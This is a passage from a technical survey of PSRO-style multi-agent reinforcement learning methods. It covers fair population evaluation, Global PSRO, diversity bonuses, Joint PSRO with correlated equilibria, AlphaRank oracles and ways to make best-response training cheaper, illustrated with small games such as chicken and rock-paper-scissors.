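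Self-Play PSRO therefore adds two policies per iteration. As in Anytime PSRO, a learner trains against the mixture while the mixture's weights adapt. A second network trains against the learner at the same time, and the mixture can give it weight before its training ends. The second network's replies change as the learner changes, so its average behaviour over the run is a randomised policy. The program stores the second network's moves and trains another network to imitate them. This imitating network then joins the population along with the ordinary best response.

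The second network learns from the same games as the first, so the method needs more computation but no extra game experience. In Leduc poker, small Battleship, repeated rock-paper-scissors and other games, exploitability fell much faster in the early iterations than with Anytime PSRO. Adding only the final version of the second network helped less than adding the average. The adapting weights were also essential, because against a fixed mixture the learner settles on one response, the second network settles on one reply to it, and the average is another deterministic policy.

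The average is not guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium, and adding a strategy that doesn't help makes the weights harder to learn. Self-Play PSRO's exploitability tended to level off higher than Anytime PSRO's and sometimes rose slightly. The paper proposes switching to Anytime PSRO after some iterations but gives no rule for when to switch.

### Comparing populations fairly

Population exploitability never rises under any solver, so a curve that never rises is not evidence of good training. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) made this point in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, the year before Anytime PSRO appeared, and Wang and Wellman later repeated it about related algorithms. A population usually contains mixtures much better than the one its solver picks. Part of Anytime PSRO's advantage therefore comes from playing a better mixture, which anyone could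 also compute at the end of an ordinary PSRO run.

They advise scoring every population with the same solver, whichever solver trained it. Many papers instead score each method with its own training solver, as did the widely used OpenSpiel code. For example, suppose policy 3 beats policy 1 by 3 points, policy 2 beats policy 3 by 2, and policy 2 beats policy 1 by 0.1. Starting from policy 1, both double oracle and fictitious play add policy 3 first, so their populations are identical. But double oracle is scored on the Nash mixture, which has exploitability 2, and fictitious play on the even mixture, which has 1.5, so fictitious play looks better. On the next iteration, double oracle adds policy 2, which is the equilibrium. Fictitious play only adds policy 3 again, yet its score improves to about 1.37.

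The same thing happens in real experiments. In Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than Nash when Wang and colleagues scored each with its own solver. The two differed little when both were scored with the Nash solver. When both were scored with projected replicator dynamics, which found safer mixtures in both populations, projected replicator dynamics had a smaller advantage that remained late in the run. Wang and colleagues recommend scoring by population exploitability where it is feasible to compute, and otherwise with whichever available solver gives the lowest curve.

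Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 13-card Goofspiel, the bidding game, and scored them all by estimated population exploitability. After 38.4 million environment steps, Anytime PSRO was at 0.223 and PSRO with Nash was at 0.411, so choosing a safer target had evidently produced a better population, not just a better final mixture. By 153.6 million steps the two were nearly level, at 0.191 and 0.193.

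### Testing each candidate before adding it

Training against the least exploitable mixture doesn't necessarily produce the most useful response. In Wang and Wellman's experiments, it was slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points in Kuhn poker, but could be slower in Blotto.

The five-policy game from earlier shows a different limitation, which is that several policies can tie as best responses. The population is A, B and C, and the outside policies D and E each beat all three. The Nash mixture has exploitability 0.5. The least exploitable mixture gives A, B and C weights of about 0.17, 0.41 and 0.42, and its exploitability is 3/7, or about 0.43. A, D and E all score 3/7 against this mixture, so Anytime PSRO has no basis for choosing D over E, and its oracle might even return A, which is already in the population.

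What matters is how good the population will be after the addition:

| Result between D and E | Population exploitability after adding D | After adding E |
|---|---|---|
| E wins by 0.5 | 0.346 | 0 |
| D wins by 0.5 | 0 | 0.309 |

Global PSRO (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) is designed to estimate these numbers directly. Each round has four steps.

1. The program collects $K$ mixtures of the population, 16 in the Leduc experiments. One comes from an ordinary solver such as Nash, and the others are uniform random draws from the simplex.
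2. A single network, which takes the mixture as an input, trains against all of them. Giving it each mixture in turn produces $K$ candidate responses.
3. For each candidate, the program imagines adding it and estimates the exploitability of the enlarged population, using the same method as Anytime PSRO. A second shared network plays the outside opponent in all $K$ tests.
4. The candidate with the lowest estimate joins the population, together with the opponent that the second network trained to attack that enlarged population.

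In the five-policy game, the Nash mixture yields D. A mixture of A, B and C drawn uniformly at random yields E about 28% of the time, D another 28%, and a copy of A, B or C the rest of the time. With 15 random mixtures, E is among the candidates more than 99% of the time. Exact tests would then pick whichever of D and E beats the other.

This works because the tests add information that the payoff table lacks. Finding that adding D leaves an exploitability of 0.346 requires training an outside opponent until it discovers E, which beats D. In so small a game, that isn't worthwhile, because training two candidates and testing two populations separately would take four runs, while double oracle needs at most two. Testing is worthwhile only if it avoids many useless additions later, or if sharing a network means the tests need little extra training.

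### What Global PSRO guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium after finitely many additions, provided that responses and tests are exact, the pool always includes the Nash mixture, and ties go to the response to that mixture. If the population stops growing, the chosen candidate is a policy already in the population, so no candidate can lower population exploitability. Adding the response to the Nash mixture can't raise exploitability either, so that response ties for best and is chosen by the tie rule. It must therefore already be in the population, and because it is a best response to the Nash mixture, the population already contains an equilibrium. The same argument applies to any other base solver that is guaranteed to converge in every two-player zero-sum game.

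They also bound the expected number of additions, but only in specially built versions of their games that defeat a given payoff-table solver. If such a game has $N$ policies, Global PSRO needs on average at most

$$\min\left\{2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},\;N-1\right\}$$

additions. $S$ is the number of policies in the equilibrium, and $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads to a particular missing member of it. With $S=1$ and $K=16$, the first expression is about 4.5 if $c=0.1$ but about 136 if $c=0.001$. Nobody knows $c$ in advance.

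The bound counts policies added, not training runs, so it leaves out the training and testing of candidates that the program discards. It also doesn't cover games in general. In the bigger-number game, Global PSRO has to add every number on the way up, just as other solvers do.

### Results on Goofspiel and smaller games

The largest experiment used 13-card Goofspiel and ran each method four times for the same number of environment steps. After 153.6 million steps, Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability was 0.046, compared with 0.191 for Anytime PSRO. The table gives the final estimates for the methods that use the payoff table to choose a target. The last column is for NeuPL, which stores the whole population in one network.

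| Solver | Standard PSRO | With a diversity bonus | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.193 | 0.211 | 0.142 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.132 |
| Uniform weights | 0.230 | 0.149 | 0.170 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 | 0.334 |

These estimates are noisy. Adding policies can't raise a population's true exploitability, yet the estimate for standard PSRO with uniform weights rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between two checkpoints, and the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084 earlier in the run. Errors of 0.03 to 0.05 are evidently common. Most of the differences in the table are too small to be reliable, but the gap between Global PSRO (0.046) and the best shared-network baseline (0.132) is larger than these errors.

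Global PSRO also reached lower population exploitability than the other methods in Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. In Kuhn poker, the Nash solver did as well or slightly better. Kuhn poker is so small that a few policies soon represent most of the game, and testing against outside opponents then reveals little more.

The ablations suggest that the gain comes from choosing among the candidates. Performance dropped most when the pool contained only the response to the base solver's mixture, and when the program generated the usual candidates but chose one at random. Random mixtures and shared networks are therefore not enough by themselves. Sampling mixtures only near the Nash mixture also made results worse. In games small enough to compute exact scores, using them instead of the estimates improved results modestly, so the estimates were good enough to guide the choice there.

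### What the selection costs

In 13-card Goofspiel, standard PSRO uses 2.4 million steps for each response. In each round, Global PSRO uses 2.4 million steps to generate candidates and another 2.4 million to test them, and it adds two policies. Both methods therefore use about the same number of steps per added policy, and each can produce roughly 60 policies with the full budget.

Global PSRO saves steps by giving each candidate only a small share of them. If the pool has 16 candidates, as in Leduc, each gets about 150,000 steps of training and another 150,000 of testing. Training and testing 16 separate networks at the full 2.4 million steps each would take 76.8 million steps per round and use up the whole budget in two rounds. Global PSRO works only to the extent that what the network learns against one mixture carries over to the others. Zhang and colleagues match the methods by environment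 steps and don't report running times, so the comparison doesn't show how much computation the extra networks and weight updates require.

### Rewarding responses for being different

A cheaper way to avoid useless additions is to reward the learner for differing from the policies already in the population. The response oracle then maximises

$$u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,d(\pi,P),$$

where $d$ measures how far the new policy is from the population and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. Policy Space Diversity PSRO, the method that Yao and colleagues introduced, compares the probabilities that policies give to each action, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Earlier methods often compared payoffs instead. Yao and colleagues object that a population can become more diverse by those measures without getting any closer to an equilibrium.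 Their own measure aims to enlarge the set of policies that the population can imitate by mixing. Enlarging that set can't raise population exploitability, but it needn't lower it either.

In the five-policy game, D scores 0.5 against the Nash mixture and E scores 0.4, so a diversity bonus changes the response from D to E if E's distance from the population exceeds D's by more than $0.1/\lambda$. Neither distance depends on whether D beats E, so the bonus picks the same policy in both versions of the game, and that policy is the wrong choice in one of them.

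On 13-card Goofspiel, the bonus lowered the final estimate for three of the four solvers and raised it slightly for Nash. Only the improvement for uniform weights, from 0.230 to 0.149, clearly exceeds the noise. Early in the run, the bonus made all four solvers worse, perhaps because the learner gave up some of its score to be different.

Testing can also be combined with diversity bonuses. Zhang and colleagues gave Global PSRO's candidates bonuses of different strengths and used the tests to choose which candidates to keep. This helped most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains elsewhere. It is probably safer than a fixed bonus, since testing can reject a candidate that is different but useless.

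### When the outside opponent is weak

All these methods depend on an opponent that can find the population's weaknesses, and a learned opponent's score is only a lower bound on exploitability. In the five-policy game, suppose E beats D but the outside opponent never discovers E. D beats everything else, so the test would put the exploitability of the population with D at zero, when the true value is 0.346.

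Estimates of *population* exploitability can be too high as well as too low. A weak opponent makes the estimate too low, while badly adjusted mixture weights make it too high. A high estimate may therefore mean that the search for the best mixture was too short.

Choosing the lowest of many estimates adds a bias of its own. If 16 candidates were equally good and the errors in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, the winner's score would on average be about 0.05 too low. Global PSRO partly guards against this with a correction. When the new policy gets little weight in the enlarged mixture, that mixture is nearly the old one, so the new opponent should do about as well against the old mixture as the old opponent did. If it doesn't, it is probably undertrained, and the program raises the candidate's score by

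$$(1-p)\Big[\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}(P)-u(\beta,\rho)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the new policy's weight, $\beta$ is the new opponent, $\rho$ is the old mixture and $\widehat{\mathcal{PE}}(P)$ is the old population's estimated exploitability. Removing this correction made results worse.

The final Goofspiel scores need similar caution because Zhang and colleagues estimated them with a longer run of the same kind of procedure that Global PSRO uses to select policies. If that procedure tends to miss some type of opponent, Global PSRO may build populations that are weak against that type, and the final scores won't reveal the weakness. This is less worrying because Global PSRO also came out ahead in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where exact calculation is possible. Training attackers from scratch with a different learning algorithm would provide an independent check on 13-card Goofspiel.

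Using only the competing methods' own policies as attackers is riskier still. Wang and colleagues tested this in a game where they could also compute exact best responses. Fictitious play had the higher true exploitability, but it looked less exploitable than the other method when tested only against the combined pool of policies. Even if every game in the pool is measured perfectly, the ranking can be wrong when one method finds a policy that exploits the other's population and the other finds nothing comparable.

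## Choosing mixtures with more players or partly shared interests

Low exploitability is a sensible goal in a two-player zero-sum game because an equilibrium mixture guarantees the player using it the value of the game. With more players or partly shared interests, an equilibrium gives no such guarantee, and some equilibria are much better for everyone than others.

### What an equilibrium no longer guarantees

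In the game of *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to swerve or to dare (drive straight on). The row driver's payoff comes first.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always dares and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, the expected payoff is $6\cdot\tfrac23+2\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{14}{3}$ for swerving and $7\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{14}{3}$ for daring, so neither driver gains by changing strategy.

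All three equilibria have zero exploitability, but a driver gets 7, 2 or about 4.67 depending on which one the drivers play. If the drivers choose separately and each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both dare and both get nothing. This is why Lanctot and colleagues warn that, outside two-player zero-sum games, a response to an equilibrium can overfit to that equilibrium.

Training can also make everyone worse off. In *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2024) use a version of the traveler's dilemma in which two players each name a number from 1 to 5. If both name $m$, each gets $m+1$. Otherwise the player with the lower number $l$ gets $l+3$ and the other gets $l-1$. Double oracle starting from 5 adds 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, because undercutting the other player by one always earns more than matching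 them. Each player's equilibrium payoff falls from 6 to 2, and only the last and worst outcome has zero exploitability.

Even in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy can lose on average when there are three players, because the other two can coordinate. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them a point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and average zero. But if two of them secretly agree to match, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses a point per game on average. Exploitability misses this risk because it measures only what players can gain by deviating alone.

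Nash equilibria are also hard to compute. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) notes that the problem is PPAD-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems with no known polynomial-time method. Much of the research has therefore moved to coarse correlated equilibria, which are easier to compute.

### Correlated equilibria

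Drivers at a real junction avoid the problem with a traffic light. In the same way, a trusted device could draw a joint choice $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ from a publicly known distribution $\sigma$ and tell each player only its own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its part. If $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$, the condition for every player $i$, recommended policy $\pi_i$ and alternative $\pi_i'$ is

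$$\sum_{\pi_{-i}}\sigma(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]\le 0.$$

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, players must decide whether to obey before they hear anything. The condition is that no player gains by committing to a fixed policy instead:

$$\sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\,u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\le\sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\,u_i(\pi).$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a device for rock-paper-scissors picks a move uniformly at random and tells both players to play it. Players who obey always tie, and a player who instead commits to a fixed move in advance also averages zero, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows the opponent will too and can win with paper, so it isn't a correlated equilibrium.

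In chicken, a device could pick each outcome except the crash with probability one third. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, so she scores 7 by obeying and would score 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, so she averages 4 by obeying and would average 3.5 by daring. Both therefore obey and average 5, more than the 14/3 they would average by mixing independently.

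A linear program can find either kind of equilibrium. It needs one variable for each joint choice, so it grows as fast as the payoff table.

### Joint PSRO

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, built these equilibria into the training loop. In their method, Joint PSRO, the solver returns a joint distribution $\sigma$ over the players' populations. In the coarse version, each player then trains one response to what the others do under $\sigma$:

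$$b_i\in\arg\max_{\pi_i\in\Pi_i}\sum_{\pi_{-i}}\sigma(\pi_{-i})\,u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Before each training game, the program draws a joint choice of policies and replaces player $i$'s policy with the learner. The other players' policies stay coordinated with one another, but the learner doesn't know which ones the program drew.

Suppose both drivers in chicken start with only "swerve". Each driver's best response is "dare", which raises its payoff from 6 to 7, so both add it. The restricted game is now the full game, and the solver might return the distribution that puts probability one third on each outcome except the crash. A learner then faces an opponent who swerves two thirds of the time, so its best fixed choice has an expected payoff of 14/3. Following the solver's recommendations gives 5, so no response improves on it and the loop stops.

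In the two-player zero-sum case, a response that scored clearly below the target mixture was a sign of failed training. Here even a perfect response scores a third of a point below the joint distribution, because the learner gives up the benefit of coordination, so a low score alone doesn't show that training failed.

The version for correlated equilibria trains a separate response for each policy that the device might recommend to a player, using only the joint choices that include that recommendation. The recommended policy is available as a response, so a score clearly below its payoff does indicate failed training. But this version needs many more training runs. If every policy has positive weight and every response is new, each player's population doubles every iteration, growing from one policy to 1,024 after ten. To limit this growth, Marris and colleagues added only the response with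 the largest gain for each player.

They prove that each version converges to its own kind of equilibrium in the full game, for any number of players. The proof uses the same argument as for double oracle and also assumes finitely many deterministic policies, exact responses and exact payoffs. The solver must also return the matching kind of equilibrium. Convergence can take exponential time in the worst case.

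Training only some players in each iteration saves work but can stall the loop. Suppose the solver alternates between two equilibria, and each player trains only when the solver returns the one that player can't improve on. Then neither player ever adds a policy, although each could improve on the other equilibrium. Marris and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every player keeps getting turns to train and that the solver returns the same distribution as long as the populations don't change.

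The proof doesn't establish which equilibrium the loop will reach. If one driver starts with "dare" and the other with "swerve", neither can improve by switching, so the loop stops in the first iteration with payoffs of 7 and 2. The restricted game has only one joint outcome, so the solver has only one equilibrium to return.

### Selecting among equilibria

When the restricted game has several correlated equilibria, Joint PSRO needs a rule to select one. *Maximum welfare* picks the highest total payoff. *Maximum Gini* spreads the probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow, by minimising $\sum_\pi\sigma(\pi)^2$. A third rule picks a random corner of the set of equilibria, so that the responses explore more widely. The first two rules give these results in chicken:

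| Equilibrium | Both swerve | Exactly one dares | Crash | Each driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing (Nash) | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4.67 |
| One third on each safe outcome | 33% | 67% | 0% | 5 |
| Maximum welfare | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5.25 |
| Maximum Gini | 26% | 59% | 15% | 4.24 |

Maximum Gini is the worst of the four to play, but it may be a good training target because it exposes the learner to more varied behaviour. Marris and colleagues found it a consistently good solver in their experiments with exact responses. As in the two-player case, the final distribution can come from a different rule.

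Maximum welfare has two weaknesses: several equilibria may tie, and the choice depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If we double the row driver's payoffs, the rule selects the equilibrium in which the row driver always dares, because its total is 14 + 2 = 16, compared with 10.5 + 5.25 = 15.75 for the equilibrium in the table. Maximum Gini always picks a single equilibrium and doesn't depend on the units.

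Marris and colleagues tested Joint PSRO on three-player Kuhn poker, on a trading game in which both players get the same payoff, and on Sheriff, a negotiation between a smuggler and an inspector. In Kuhn poker, several solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. In the trading game, every solver that returned an exact coarse correlated equilibrium reached the best possible total payoff, while the traditional PSRO solvers did not. Joint PSRO also reached the best total payoff in Sheriff.

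These high payoffs depended partly on how the response oracle broke ties. In *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024) repeated the method with an oracle that chose randomly among equally good actions. It still converged to equilibria, but in the trading game and Sheriff these no longer had the highest total payoff. According to the paper, the standard oracle always picked the first of several equally good actions, which happened to help the players coordinate.

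### AlphaRank and its response oracle

AlphaRank avoids the selection problem by giving a single answer for every game. It treats each joint choice as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from one point to another if a single player would gain by changing policy to get there. A random walk then follows the arrows, with a tiny chance of moving against them, and each point is weighted by the share of time the walk spends there. Nearly all the weight falls on *sink components*, groups of points that the arrows lead into but not out of. In chicken, these are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver dares, so each outcome gets half the weight and each driver's average payoff is 4.5.

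In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) used AlphaRank as a solver and found that ordinary best responses don't suit it. AlphaRank's arrows show only whether a change is an improvement, whereas a best response also depends on the size of each win.

The problem appears in the earlier three-policy game, where A beats C by 2, B beats A by 1, and C beats B by 1. Suppose the full game also contains a policy X that beats all three by 0.1. AlphaRank on the full game would put all its weight on X. If the population starts with C, ordinary best responses add A and then B. These three policies form a cycle, so AlphaRank weights them equally. Against that mixture A scores 1/3 and X only 0.1, so the oracle returns A again and the loop stops without finding X.

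Muller and colleagues therefore define a *preference-based* oracle, which maximises the total weight of the opponents that the new policy beats. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it returns

$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_j\sigma(\pi_j)\,\mathbf{1}\big[u(\pi,\pi_j)>0\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A, B and C each beat one third of the mixture, while X beats all of it, so the oracle returns X. With separate populations, the oracle instead adds up the weight of the joint choices that the player would improve by switching to the new policy. It does this separately for each sink component.

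For symmetric two-player games, Muller and colleagues prove that training with this oracle ends with a population that contains at least a cycle within the full game's single sink component (or the whole component if it is one policy). With separate populations, training can miss every sink component. It is guaranteed to find every policy in at least one sink component only if the oracle must return new policies whenever any have a positive score. This guarantee does not cover total payoff.

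Standard reinforcement learning can replace this oracle if the same policy always wins between any given pair and the reward is for winning. When chance affects the result, maximizing the average win rate is different from beating the most opponents. A policy that wins 60% of games against every opponent beats them all. One that wins 95% against half of them and 45% against the rest has a higher average win rate, 70%, but beats only half.

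In random games with up to five players and 30 policies each, the preference-based oracle found more of the sink components than ordinary best responses did. AlphaRank also reduced exploitability fastest in three-player Leduc poker. Marris and colleagues point out that AlphaRank's computation grows with the cube of the number of joint choices, which limits it to small populations when there are many players.

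### Joint PSRO with neural networks

Joint PSRO's first experiments used exact responses in small games. Liu and colleagues' NeuPL-JPSRO replaces these with responses learned by reinforcement learning and stores every player's policies in one shared network. Each iteration trains responses against a frozen copy of the existing policies, then trains the shared network to imitate the new responses without changing the old ones. Another network predicts the payoff table, so the program doesn't have to simulate every combination of policies. If the shared network copied every policy perfectly, the method would be the same as Joint PSRO and the convergence theorem would apply.

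In six games small enough to check exactly, the amount players could still gain by deviating shrank about as fast as it did with exact Joint PSRO. The network stored up to 64 policies per player in some of these games.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simulated running cheetah in which one player controls the back legs and the other the front legs. Both get the same reward, which makes the goal easier to state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the remaining difficulty in such games is getting the players to settle on the same optimum. At first, the back-leg player learned to lift its unskilled partner off the ground. With later policies, the two players ran together, and after 16 iterations the average return was higher than with self-play.

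The largest test was a four-player game of capture-the-flag with two teams. Nobody can compute exact best responses in this game, so Liu and colleagues trained six attackers against the result of each iteration and kept the best score. Attackers found improvements in the first five iterations but none in the sixth. Attackers that had to learn to see and remember from scratch did much worse than those that started with parts of the trained network. If Liu and colleagues had used only attackers trained from scratch, they would have wrongly concluded that no improvement was possible after three iterations.

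### Training for higher total payoffs

Selection rules are limited to outcomes that the strategies in the population can produce. Finding the best correlated equilibrium of the full game is much harder than solving the restricted game's linear program. *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021), which extends PSRO to very large numbers of players, cites a proof that steering learning towards high-welfare equilibria is NP-hard in general.

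Wang and Wellman instead change what the responses maximise. One version gives some weight to the other player's payoff:

$$\alpha\,u_i+(1-\alpha)\,u_{-i}.$$

Another version replaces the second term with the product of the two payoffs, and a third penalises the difference between them. All three used the Nash solver in a game where two players bargain over items:

| Response objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
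|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Own payoff and the other's | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Own payoff and the product | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |
| Own payoff minus the difference | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |

The total of 12.68 was higher than that of any pair of policies in the populations trained only on each player's own payoff, even those that used the maximum-welfare solver, so no selection rule could have reached it in those populations. But a higher total doesn't necessarily help every player. Player 2 did worse in the second row than in the first.

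With these objectives, a response is no longer a best response, so the loop may stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, if $\alpha$ is below 3/4, the response to 5 is another 5. Both players keep their payoff of 6, although either could gain a point by undercutting. In the bargaining game, Wang and Wellman trained separate deviating policies and found that a player could gain only about 0.01 by deviating.

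Accepting a little exploitability can be worthwhile. In an experiment in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), allowing exploitability to rise from 0 to 0.1 increased the total payoff from 0.4 to 1.0.

Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the player's own payoff as the objective but also steer training towards cooperative behaviour. In each iteration, they build a policy that imitates play with high total payoffs, then train a response that stays close to that policy. In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, this method tended to find equilibria with higher total payoffs than those found by ordinary PSRO, without any extra simulation.

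## Making each best response cheaper

Whichever mixture the solver picks, a response to it still has to be trained. Some methods shorten the wall-clock time this takes without reducing the computation, some need fewer games, and some don't use reinforcement learning at all.

### Starting from an old policy

The easiest way to reduce the number of training games is a *warm start*, which gives the new policy the network weights of a policy already in the population instead of random ones. The new policy then doesn't have to relearn basic skills such as reading the board. Training still aims for the same best response, so the convergence proof for exact responses still applies.

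In practice, the new policy may remain similar to the old one. Lian (2024) argues in *Fusion-PSRO* that an inherited policy retains behavior suited to earlier opponents, which limits its exploration against new ones.

A warm start can also hide failed training. If a learner starts as a copy of a policy in the Nash mixture and learns nothing, it still ties with that mixture, which looks like convergence. Such a tie is worth checking by repeating the run from random weights, because a failed run then usually loses clearly.

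Lian's alternative is to start from an average of several policies. The program takes the policies with the highest probabilities $p_i$ in the player's equilibrium mixture and averages their network weights $\theta_i$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}}.$$

The exponentials make the shares more even, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become shares of 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258. The averaging needs no extra training. Lian reports lower exploitability with it for nearly every PSRO variant tested, in matrix games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

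However, averaging weights resembles averaging behaviour only when the networks are similar. For example, two small networks can both output their input $x$ by computing $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$, but with their two internal units in opposite order. Each weight in one network is the negative of the matching weight in the other, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Fusion-PSRO's policies descend from one another, which should make such mismatches less likely.

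### Training several levels at once

Even with warm starts, each training run in PSRO can't start until the previous one finishes. *Deep Cognitive Hierarchies*, a parallel version by Lanctot and colleagues, uses more machines to run several at the same time. It fixes the number of levels in advance and starts one process for each player at each level, so two players with ten levels need 20 processes. Each process trains one policy against a mixture of policies from lower levels, and the processes exchange copies through a shared disk. The copies are always slightly out of date, so no level trains against exactly the mixture that PSRO would have used.

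A few levels may be enough. On the largest of three laser-tag maps, policies that had learned independently lost 71.7% of their score when paired with a partner from another run. The loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five, and 15.0% with ten, so going from five levels to ten reduced it by only 0.6 percentage points.

In other games, the number of processes needed is hard to guess beforehand. McAleer and colleagues estimate that Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the board game Stratego, might need hundreds. In random matrix games, the changing lower levels described earlier usually kept the method from converging, even with exact best responses. Gradually lowering the learning rate solved this, but the right schedule is hard to find and can slow training.

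*Pipeline PSRO* stops the lower levels from changing by freezing policies one at a time, from the bottom up. Every policy is either frozen or active. The lowest active policy trains against the Nash mixture of the frozen policies, and each active policy above it trains against the Nash mixture of all the policies below it. When the lowest active policy stops improving, the program freezes it and adds a new active policy at the top. The program cannot freeze any other active policy, however well that policy is doing.

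This condition preserves PSRO's convergence. When the program freezes a policy, every opponent in its target mixture is already frozen, so the policy is a response to the same mixture PSRO would have used. With exact responses, the method is therefore equivalent to double oracle. If the program froze a higher policy first, that policy would be a response to opponents that were still changing.

In rock-paper-scissors with rock frozen and two active policies, the lower policy learns paper. Once it beats rock, the Nash mixture that the upper policy trains against shifts towards paper, and the upper policy begins to learn scissors. By the time the program freezes paper, scissors is already partly trained.

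Pipeline PSRO saves elapsed time, not computation. Practice against unfinished opponents is worth less than practice against the final mixture, so McAleer and colleagues expect the speed-up to be smaller than the number of workers. Suppose there are $W$ workers and a fraction $h$ of the early practice carries over. Each response gets $W-1$ periods of early practice and one period against its final target, so the speed-up is

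$$1+h(W-1).$$

In Leduc poker, the pipeline with three workers reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as three workers that all trained against the same mixture, which were only slightly faster than ordinary PSRO. A twofold speed-up with three workers would mean that about half of the early practice carried over and that the run used 50% more total computation.

After 820,000 episodes, the population won 65% to 81% of its Barrage Stratego games against each of four existing programs. Earlier Barrage programs could not beat even intermediate human players, so these win rates are weak evidence about the population's exploitability.

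### Combining what is known about each opponent

The mix of opponents for a new best response often includes policies that earlier learners have already faced. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) introduces *Mixed-Oracles*, which avoids repeating that work by training only against the opponent's newest policy and reusing earlier results for the rest.

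For each opponent policy $\pi_j$, the program stores a value function $Q_j(o,a)$. This is the score to expect from taking action $a$ after observation $o$ and then playing as well as possible against $\pi_j$. To respond to a mixture $\sigma$, the program averages these values and takes the action with the highest result:

$$Q_\sigma(o,a)=\sum_j\sigma(\pi_j)\,Q_j(o,a).$$

In a game with a single move, this is exact. In the earlier example with policies A and B, training against each separately produced X and Z but never Y, which scores 0.3 against both. Accurate value functions would also include Y's scores. With equal weights on A and B, the averages are 0 for X, 0.3 for Y and 0 for Z, so the combined policy plays Y.

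In longer games the combination may not be a best response, because each $Q_j$ is calculated as if the learner will know which opponent it faces. Suppose the learner can stop immediately for 0.6 points or continue and choose left or right. Left scores 1 against A and 0 against B, right does the reverse, and the learner can't find out which opponent it faces before choosing.

| First move | Value against A | Value against B | Average of the values | True score against an even mixture |
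|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The combined policy continues and averages 0.5, while a best response stops and gets 0.6.

Smith and colleagues' version also keeps the weights fixed during play. In the two-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a rock player or a paper player, it would play paper twice and average 1 point instead of 1.5. Updating the weights after the first round would correct this, but updating would not help with the choice between stopping and continuing, because the learner sees no evidence there.

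These errors make the stopping test less reliable, because a better response may still exist even when the combined policy fails to beat its target. Playing the combined policy also takes more computation, since at each move the program has to run a network for every opponent with positive weight.

Even so, Mixed-Oracles needed only about a quarter of PSRO's training steps in Gathering and ended with about 30% less regret. In that game, two players harvest apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. In Leduc poker, Mixed-Oracles reached a similar result with far fewer steps. Smith and colleagues measured regret only against policies from the run itself and a few from separate PSRO runs. An exact best response might have found more weaknesses, and Leduc poker is small enough that they could have computed one.

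Mixed-Oracles works only with two players. For games with more players, Smith and colleagues propose *Mixed-Opponents*, which averages the opponents' value functions instead of the learner's and trains the learner against the resulting policy. Suppose one opponent's value function assigns 1 to rock, 0.6 to scissors and −1 to paper, so it always plays rock. Another's assigns 1 to paper, 0.6 to scissors and −1 to rock, so it always plays paper. Scissors has the highest average value, so the learner trains against a policy that plays scissors, which neither opponent ever does.

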